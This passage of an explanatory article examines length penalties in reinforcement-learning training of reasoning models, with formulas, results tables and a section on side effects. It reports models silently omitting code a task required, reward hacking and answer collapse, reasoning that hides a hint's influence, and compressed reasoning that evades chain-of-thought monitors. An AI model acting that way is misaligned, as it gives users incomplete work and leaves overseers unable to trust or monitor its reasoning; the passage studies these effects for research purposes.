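With half of the correct answers short and $d = 0.5$, as in that project, the threshold is a pass rate of two thirds. With $d = 0.2$, it would be 89%. As the Metis models improved, more prompts passed the threshold, so training began to make every correct derivation longer than about 1,240 tokens less likely on those prompts.

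Any response with a below-average reward gets a negative advantage, so a negative advantage does not by itself mean that the optimum has changed. If the policy could set each response's probability separately, it would move toward shorter correct answers. But a real model uses the same weights for all its responses, so the update can also weaken valid reasoning steps that the model needs for harder problems.

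*Think Twice* sets the advantage of a correct response to zero whenever it would be negative. DRPO compares correct answers only with each other and gives each a positive weight that shrinks with length. Both methods avoid directly lowering the probability of correct responses, but they still favor brevity, because raising the probability of short answers leaves less for the others.

### How the averaging can favor length

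Even with no length penalty, the way software averages the update over tokens can change how long responses become. The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its own length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that this reinforces tokens more strongly in short correct responses than in long ones, and discourages tokens less in long wrong responses than in short ones. If two wrong responses have the same advantage and contain 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, each token of the longer one is discouraged an eighth as much.

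They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. Their version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and omits the division by the standard deviation. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO kept producing longer responses after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented most of that growth, and wrong answers in particular became much shorter. An increase in response length during training is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more deeply.

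The task reward is the same in both versions, so the best policy for it is too. The division changes only the direction of the update, but that can be enough to make a model worse for a time. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, constructs an example with three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 100 steps |
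| Short success | 10% | 1 step |
| Long success | 80% | 100 steps |

Because of its length, the short success gets 100 times the weight of the others. The update makes it more likely, but takes so much probability from the long success that failure also becomes slightly more likely. In this example, the success rate falls only if the other outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short success. If all successes had one length and all failures had another, the update would still improve the success rate.

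Giving every response equal influence reduces the extra noise from long responses but can distort the direction of the update. In a separate simulation, Schwab found that training with length normalization first lost reward, then recovered and overtook training without it, so a wrong direction at one point doesn't imply a worse final result. Schwab also cites work by Ding and colleagues on whether an update can follow the correct gradient and still be neutral toward length.

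*DAPO* averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so each token has the same weight regardless of which response it is in. The stated aim was to learn more from good long responses and discourage gibberish in bad ones. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%, and response length grew more steadily.

### Prices that depend on the problem

Several designs charge less for length on hard problems. ALP, short for adaptive length penalty, multiplies the price per token by the model's success rate on the prompt. In the form that Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested, a response earns

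$$R - \lambda\, \ell \cdot \max\!\left(\text{acc}(x), \tfrac{1}{G}\right),$$

where $\text{acc}(x)$ is the share of correct responses in a group of $G$. On a problem that the model never solves, with 16 responses per group, the price is a sixteenth of the full one.

ALP has a moderate effect on the three-strategy example. A fixed penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens makes guessing best. Under ALP with the same $\lambda$, a model that works carefully succeeds 85% of the time, so its penalty is 0.0425 per 1,000 tokens. This is just below the level at which guessing would become best, so careful work remains best. But a high success rate doesn't prove that a problem is easy. A model that derives every answer in full succeeds 95% of the time because it uses 10,000 tokens, and ALP penalizes those tokens at nearly the full rate.

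Other designs use difficulty in different ways:

- *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) describes a penalty that starts only after accuracy passes a threshold and becomes stronger as accuracy rises.
- *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) increases the charge on long correct answers with the number of correct answers in the group. Responses over the cap score −1, below the 0 for a wrong answer.
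- *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses the factor $1 + \alpha/\ell^{\gamma}$, which changes less and less as responses get longer. With $\gamma = 1$, going from 200 tokens to 400 costs 37 times as much as going from 6,000 to 10,000.
- *ERR+* (2026) describes a bonus or charge based on length relative to the group. Wrong answers can receive the charge but never the bonus. Its limits on both keep one extremely long response from making all the others look alike.

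The last design still keeps pushing the model toward shorter answers on problems it can't solve. Every wrong answer longer than the group average loses reward, and the average falls as those answers become rarer, so even shorter wrong answers then lose reward. Kimi k1.5 had a similar rule, and Li and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried it.

An engineer can also put the token budget in the prompt, as in a method called L1. One version of L1 subtracts an amount proportional to $|\ell - \ell_T|$ from the reward, where $\ell$ is the length of the response and $\ell_T$ is the length specified in the prompt. Users can then choose between a short guess and a full derivation after training, so the engineer doesn't have to set one penalty per token for everyone. But if the prompt specifies 4,000 tokens, a model that can answer in 200 would get a higher reward by padding its answer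 to 4,000. Another version treats the number as a maximum, which removes that reason to pad.

### Token savings and accuracy

The table compares each penalty with the same or closely related training without one. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Penalty | Source | Test and model size | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR3 | Li and colleagues | AIME 2024, 7 billion | 11,079 to 7,923 | 57.1% to 60.1% |
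| GR3 | Li and colleagues | MATH500, 7 billion | 5,006 to 1,764 | 92.1% to 94.0% |
| GR3 | Li and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, 7 billion | 10,956 to 7,504 | 42.4% to 41.6% |
| ALP | Nohara and colleagues | AIME 2024, 4 billion | Over 12,000 to about 6,600 | 19.5% to 24.7% |
| GRPO-λ | Dai and colleagues | AIME 2024, 8 billion | 15,154 to 8,714 | 72.7% to 74.4% |
| Correct answers only | Li and colleagues | Four math tests, 7 billion | 2,975 to 1,841 | 7.1% lower |
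| DRPO | Li and colleagues | Four math tests, 7 billion | 3,053 to 1,502 | 2.6% lower |

Length penalties commonly shorten responses by a third to a half, often with no loss of accuracy and sometimes with a gain. Each team tuned its own method, so the differences between methods are less reliable than this general pattern. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), accuracy fell from about 82% to 74% as responses shortened under a fixed penalty. With a penalty relative to the group, length fell from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 and accuracy stayed near 82%.

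Nohara and colleagues provide the best controlled comparison. They trained three models with the same setup and varied the type and strength of the penalty. The methods they could reproduce, including DRPO and ALP, had similar relationships between length and accuracy. In many cases, accuracy rose with length and then leveled off or fell. On one of the three models, though, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized run.

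A length penalty can't raise the highest accuracy any policy could reach. If it makes a trained model more accurate, it has helped training get closer to a policy that was already best for the task. The peak in accuracy is therefore evidence about the penalty's effect on learning, and it doesn't show that the penalty left the best policy unchanged.

The best response length also depends on how people use the model. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers per problem and found that the most common answer kept becoming more accurate with length, even after the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving. Individual answers also varied more as reasoning got longer. A user who takes a majority vote would therefore want longer responses than one who asks once.

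In training on human preferences, a length penalty can also offset a reward model's bias toward long responses. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model with ordinary GRPO, its score on the Arena-Hard test rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but its average response doubled to 2,343 tokens. With GR3, the score rose to 92.8 and the average response was 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training.

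### Whether the price is right

The best defense of a length penalty is that generating more tokens with a large model adds expense, makes users wait longer and uses more energy, as Arora and Zanette point out. If the designer cares about these effects, a penalty on tokens is part of the task reward, and the remaining question is whether its size matches the actual expense, delay and energy use.

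A linear length penalty is easy to check against the cost of generating tokens. Suppose 1,000 tokens cost one cent. If a correct answer is worth 40 cents, the penalty should be 0.025 per 1,000 tokens. If it is worth five dollars, the penalty should be 0.002, and deriving the answer in full is clearly best. The penalty inside *DAPO*'s buffer, 12 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, would be right only if a correct answer were worth about 8 cents.

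Relative penalties don't correspond to any such cost. A token costs the same to generate whether the other responses in its group varied in length by 100 tokens or by 1,000, but the correct-only penalty is ten times as large in the first case. It also doesn't penalize tokens in wrong answers, although the provider pays for those too. Lowering the penalty on hard problems has a similar weakness, because even a uniform penalty lets a model use more tokens on a hard problem whenever they add enough accuracy.

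These departures from real cost have a practical purpose. A linear penalty on every response reflects the cost of tokens most accurately, but it trains a model that rarely succeeds to stop attempting problems. Penalizing only correct answers on well-solved problems avoids discouraging attempts at hard ones. The same engineer may therefore have good reason to train with a penalty that doesn't match the bill, and can check the results against the real token price afterward. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, the penalty saved about 1,200 tokens per problem on MATH500 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. At one cent per 1,000 tokens, that is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth less than about $1.20. On AIME 2024, the penalty saved 5,000 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by two points, so the limit is about $2.50.

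## What models trained under these penalties do differently

Training on math problems rewards correct final answers and, under a length penalty, shorter responses. It doesn't reward candor, or care in other kinds of work, but it can change both because the same weights produce every response. Attributing such a change to the penalty requires a comparison model that had the same training without it. Further training should strengthen the new behavior if it earns more training reward. Otherwise the behavior is incidental and might not appear with different data or another random seed.

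### Brevity outside math

Arora and Zanette, who penalize length only in correct answers, trained on math alone but also tested their models on logic puzzles and common-sense questions. These are the average tokens and accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before training | Trained, no penalty | Trained, $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% |
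| Logic puzzles | 3,905 tokens, 82.6% | 3,411 tokens, 82.2% | 1,627 tokens, 77.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 727 tokens, 67.0% | 623 tokens, 66.2% | 415 tokens, 65.3% |

The model trained without a penalty also became somewhat briefer, which Arora and Zanette attribute to software that divides each response's update by its length. Compared with this control, the penalty halved response length on both the logic puzzles and MATH500, and accuracy on the puzzles fell by 4.5 points. (Runs with different seeds varied by about 2 points.) The training data contained no logic puzzles, so the training reward can't have made short solutions to them optimal. Instead, the model had learned to write less in general. Other researchers also found that a learned length bias carries over from one domain to another, in a far larger set of experiments that took about 200,000 GPU-hours.

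### A search for side effects

In February and March 2026, two researchers spent two weeks looking for side effects of this penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 math problems from Arora and Zanette's collection. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had trained. Their main comparison was between models trained for 100 steps with $\alpha = 0.4$ and with $\alpha = 0$, so most of their tests have a proper control.

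To check that training hadn't damaged the model's mathematical ability, the researchers tested it on AIME 2025, which is too recent to be in Qwen3's training data. They saw no decline. But they took only one response per problem at each checkpoint, and with 30 problems that leaves a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. They would have noticed a breakdown but could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

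In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". Before training, the model recited the text word by word and answered correctly 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, it answered correctly 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it checked the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed the model's plan as well as its wording.

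With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The paragraph method accounts for eight of the 16 failures. The other eight are close to the six failures before training, so the shortcut explains nearly all the increase. But the comparison is with the untrained model, not with the $\alpha = 0$ run, so some of the change might have happened without a penalty.

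The shortcut probably isn't optimal, even under the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer loses at most 40% of its reward, so a method that is right 94% of the time beats any method that is right less than 56% of the time, however short its responses are. The paragraph method's success rate is unknown, but if it usually misses the error, the model is applying a habit that worked in math to a task where it doesn't work.

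The researchers found a subtler shortcut in a coding benchmark. Each task asks the model to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the complete, working code. Their most compressed model, trained for 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ and then 60 more at 0.6, had a sharp drop in success rate on two tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped near where the old method had been, leaving out the methods after it.

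None of the missing methods needed any changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method had to call the new function, performance recovered fully. The model was skipping text it only had to copy. The researchers call this a nuanced form of laziness that still completes the task in essence. That seems generous, since a user who replaced the old file with the new one would lose part of the program. A second language model that read the first model's reasoning couldn't detect that the code would be incomplete.

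The control for the coding test was a model trained for 100 steps without a penalty, so the penalized model had also trained for 60 steps longer. Leaving out text that doesn't affect the answer is optimal in math because it shortens a correct response at no risk, but in the coding task it breaks an explicit instruction. Training that checked the returned code would presumably have discouraged the omission.

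The models also refused differently. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, terse refusals were more common with the penalty, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B (3.5 standard errors), 8 for Arora and Zanette's model (7.1 standard errors) and 3 for Nemotron (2.4 standard errors). Refusals with an explanation became rarer. The compliance rate changed only slightly, and not in a consistent direction. A terse refusal is the shortest way to decline, but the math training contained no requests to decline, so this too is a habit carried over from a different kind of task.

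In everyday conversation, models trained with and without the penalty performed nearly the same. A judge model compared their answers to 100 prompts from real users, checking for confident falsehoods, confusion, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information. Because the test was small, a fault that appears in 20% of answers would have had to become about 11 percentage points more or less common to stand out from chance.

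These mild results don't show that the penalty is harmless at its optimum. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns about 0.09 more reward. These runs used a KL penalty of only 0.001, so if the group's average stayed fixed, the optimal policy would multiply the shorter answer's odds by about $\exp(92)$ and write almost only the shortest correct answers. The sprint's briefest model still used about 15% of its original tokens, and the researchers struggled to shorten its output further without ruining its abilities. Training for more than 160 steps could produce behavior not seen in these results.

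### Whether shorter reasoning is less faithful

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that this is difficult to measure fully, so researchers often examine only cases in which an addition to the prompt changes the answer. In a typical test, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as that a Stanford professor favors a certain option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model acknowledges in it that the hint played a part.

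Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful. Two other researchers found the opposite, using 5,000 questions and several kinds of hint. In all three models, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty, and roughly linearly with how much training had shortened the model's reasoning on MATH500.

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an admission. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The two researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning said the answer depended on the hint. Suppose the model writes that the professor favors option A, adds that it should solve the problem independently, and then picks A because of the hint. The word search counts this reasoning as faithful, but the judge does not. The judge's verdict is closer to what most people mean by honesty, since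 the model has denied the influence that decided its answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. It covers 100 cases in which a hint changed the answer:

| What the reasoning does | Before the penalty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Says the answer depends on the hint | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but claims not to rely on it | 40 | 10 |
| Doesn't mention the hint | 40 | 60 |
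| **Faithful by word search** | **60%** | **40%** |
| **Faithful by dependence** | **20%** | **30%** |

A length penalty favors dropping remarks that don't contribute to the answer, such as a mention of the hint followed by a denial. That would explain the decline in the word search, but not why more of the reasoning openly relies on the hint.

The two researchers applied both measures to Arora and Zanette's models. The word search reproduced the published figures within the 95% confidence interval for all but one model. The judge's faithfulness scores rose with the penalty, so both findings can be true of the same models.

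The reproduction worked only after the researchers tried the hint in several places. Putting it at the start, middle or end of the prompt gave quite different faithfulness rates, even with the same word search. For most of their own tests, they put the hint in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers. Placement also affects which cases the measure includes, because the measure excludes cases where the hint doesn't change the answer.

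Perhaps short responses were always more faithful, and training simply made short responses more common. To test this, the researchers combined the trained model's mix of lengths with the original model's faithfulness at each length:

$$F_{\text{expected}} = \sum_{\ell} p_{\text{trained}}(\ell)\, f_{\text{original}}(\ell),$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}(\ell)$ is the share of the trained model's responses in length range $\ell$, and $f_{\text{original}}(\ell)$ is the share of the original model's responses in that range that were faithful. For the most heavily penalized model, this accounts for only about 41% of the rise. The other 59% is a difference between responses of similar length.

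However, responses of similar length may answer questions of different difficulty. The trained model may use 400 tokens on a question for which the original model would have used 1,500, so the comparison mixes different questions. Training may also have changed which questions the hint can affect. Restricting the comparison to questions on which the hint changed both models' answers would address both problems.

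The researchers also showed each model its earlier reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They then asked a negated version of the question to cancel out any tendency to say yes. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, penalized models were more likely to report using it. This held even when a penalized model was given the original model's reasoning instead of its own, so the difference doesn't come only from the reasoning shown to the model.

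It is still unclear why a penalty on long math solutions should make a model more candid about hints. The math problems contained no hints, and the reward function neither rewarded admitting to hints nor penalized hiding them, so the effect appears to be an unintended result of training. The researchers looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to faithfulness. They found one that could make the model's reasoning more faithful but not less, and suspected that it represented putting the hint into words.

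Arora and Zanette found that the penalty also reduced backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider a step, from 19.14 instances per response to 6.39 on MATH500. Shorter responses would contain fewer instances anyway, so they also measured how often the word "wait" appeared per token, and that rate fell during training too. The longest correct solution to a problem usually had a higher rate than the shortest, so a penalty that favors the shortest solution discourages backtracking directly.

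On the hinted questions, by contrast, responses with more backtracking were more likely to be faithful than others of equal length, and in short responses the penalized model backtracked more than the original did. The researchers speculate that a model may alternate between its own answer and the suggested one until it cites the hint to choose between them, but they found no further evidence for this.

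### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model under pressure to be brief might also settle on an answer before working it out. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this early commitment in models that had learned to cheat. In some training runs, the question's number was secretly the correct answer; in others, the checker also accepted any answer divisible by 5. After each step of reasoning, they measured how strongly the model favored its final answer. Confidence tended to be high from early on in responses that relied on a shortcut, and to rise gradually in honest ones.

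The comparison included models trained with a sound reward, but none trained with a length penalty. The flawed rewards are enough to explain the early commitment, so the result isn't evidence that brevity causes it. A length penalty would even discourage part of this behavior, because the cheating models kept writing plausible reasoning after they had chosen an answer, and the penalty would reduce their reward for that extra text. The optimal policy for such a model would then be to give the answer and stop. Taking the same measurement in models trained with and without a length penalty would show whether the penalty also harms honest reasoning.

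In one case, a model did stop reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A correct prediction scored 3 and a wrong one −3, with up to 1 point added or subtracted for format. The stated reward had no term for length. After about 23,000 steps, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped. Responses then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level.

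Mule and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the cause is uncertain. A response cut off at the 3,600-token output limit would have no answer and would presumably score −3 or −4, compared with −2 for a wrong answer in the right format. The burst of long responses may therefore have taught the model to be brief, in which case the output limit caused the collapse. Alternatively, training may have become unstable for some other reason, and the model stopped reasoning as a result.

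The reward would not have brought the reasoning back, because reasoning hardly helped on the task. A version of the model that learned from labeled examples to give only the answer was right 77% of the time, against 71% for the best version with coherent reasoning. Nine-token answers were thus at least close to optimal under the training reward. But they weren't inevitable, since a model that had first learned from examples of reasoning still reasoned coherently after the same kind of reinforcement learning.

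To prevent the collapse, Mule and colleagues also tried penalizing responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthening the KL penalty. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. This behavior is easier to explain than the collapse, because repetition avoids the penalty on short responses and longer responses were not penalized.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

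Developers use a second model to read a model's reasoning and look for cheating or harmful plans. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties as one reason this monitoring may become less effective, because they encourage compressed reasoning.

The theory supports the concern that a length penalty can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.025 per 1,000 tokens, a 30-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.00075. The optimal policy keeps the sentence only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 0.075 percentage points. A sentence that is useful only to a monitor doesn't raise that chance, so the optimal policy drops it. It would keep the steps the model needs to find the answer, but the model gains by writing them in any shorthand it can still use, even if a person can't read it.

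The measurements are less clear. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring improves as models think longer, and that monitoring their reasoning works far better than monitoring only their actions and final outputs. But letting a finished model think longer is different from training it with a weaker length penalty, which may even have the opposite effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that allowing longer contexts during training may reduce that gain, even when it improves performance.

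In the most direct test, researchers trained a reasoning model with various incentives, including length penalties, and found no consistent effect on whether a monitor could infer an important hidden fact from the model's reasoning. They controlled for accuracy, which matters because a penalty that makes a model worse at a task can also change how its reasoning reads. An average over many tasks can still hide opposite effects. In the two-week sprint, one penalty made Qwen3-4B more open about hints but also led it to omit code without any sign of this in its reasoning.

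How reasoning is shortened may also matter. In another project, researchers trained a model on pairs of better and worse responses, with no length penalty in the reward, and included alignment in the training objective. This shortened reasoning by 19.3% with a substantially smaller loss of trustworthiness, which suggests that some of the harm comes from what the training leaves out rather than from brevity itself.

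### Larger budgets that go unused

A model trained with a tight cap may keep its responses short even when users allow much longer ones. If the prompt doesn't state the limit, the optimal policy for the cap does this, because it receives the same prompt as in training and responds in the same way.

Two models trained under caps of about 8,000 tokens, the one from Liu, Zhou and colleagues and the Skywork model, seem to keep their responses short even when they have room for longer ones. Both did so on AIME, though only the first lost accuracy. Each was compared with the same model before this training, so the results can't separate the effect of the cap from that of other parts of the training.

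Stating a larger budget in the prompt may not help either. Before training any models with their penalty, Arora and Zanette asked two existing reasoning models to solve MATH500 problems in fewer than a given number of tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,435 tokens with a limit of 256 and 3,815 with a limit of 4,096, so a budget 16 times as large made its responses only 11% longer. A model may ignore a stated budget because it never learned to follow one, so this failure alone doesn't show that a penalty has done damage.

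Some evidence suggests that models trained under these penalties can still reason at length. When the two researchers told the penalized Qwen3-4B to check the spelling step by step, it went back to examining every word. This worked without retraining, which suggests that the penalty had changed the model's default method without erasing the old one. However, a spelling check is a simple procedure, and a model may not recover the ability to write long mathematical derivations as easily. The Skywork model also returned to longer reasoning after its cap was raised, but only with further training.

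### Agents close to a limit

An agent with a limit on turns has good reason to hurry near the end. Suppose it has written a repair that is 60% likely to work, and six turns remain. It can submit the repair now or test it first. Testing takes four turns 80% of the time and ten turns otherwise, and a tested repair works 90% of the time. The expected rewards, derived here, depend on the score for running out of turns:

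| Choice with six turns left | Running out scores 0 | Running out scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Submit untested | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Test first | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The penalty makes it optimal to skip the test only when the turn limit is close. With at least ten turns left, testing would earn 0.90 under either rule.

The habit becomes harmful if the limit changes. The agent's history shows how many turns it has used but not how many it has left. An agent trained with a limit of 50 turns could learn to submit untested work at turn 44, and then do so in a product that allows 200.

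Turns shrank in the unmasked *ScienceIDE* run but not in the masked run, which served as a control. The shorter turns lowered the reward, so they were a failure of learning rather than the optimal response to the limit.

Developers could check for a learned habit of hurrying by pausing a trained agent at turn 44 and telling it, in separate trials, that it has either 6 or 156 turns left. If it skips the test only when told it has 6, it is responding to the limit. If it skips the test in both trials, it has probably learned to hurry at that point regardless of the limit.
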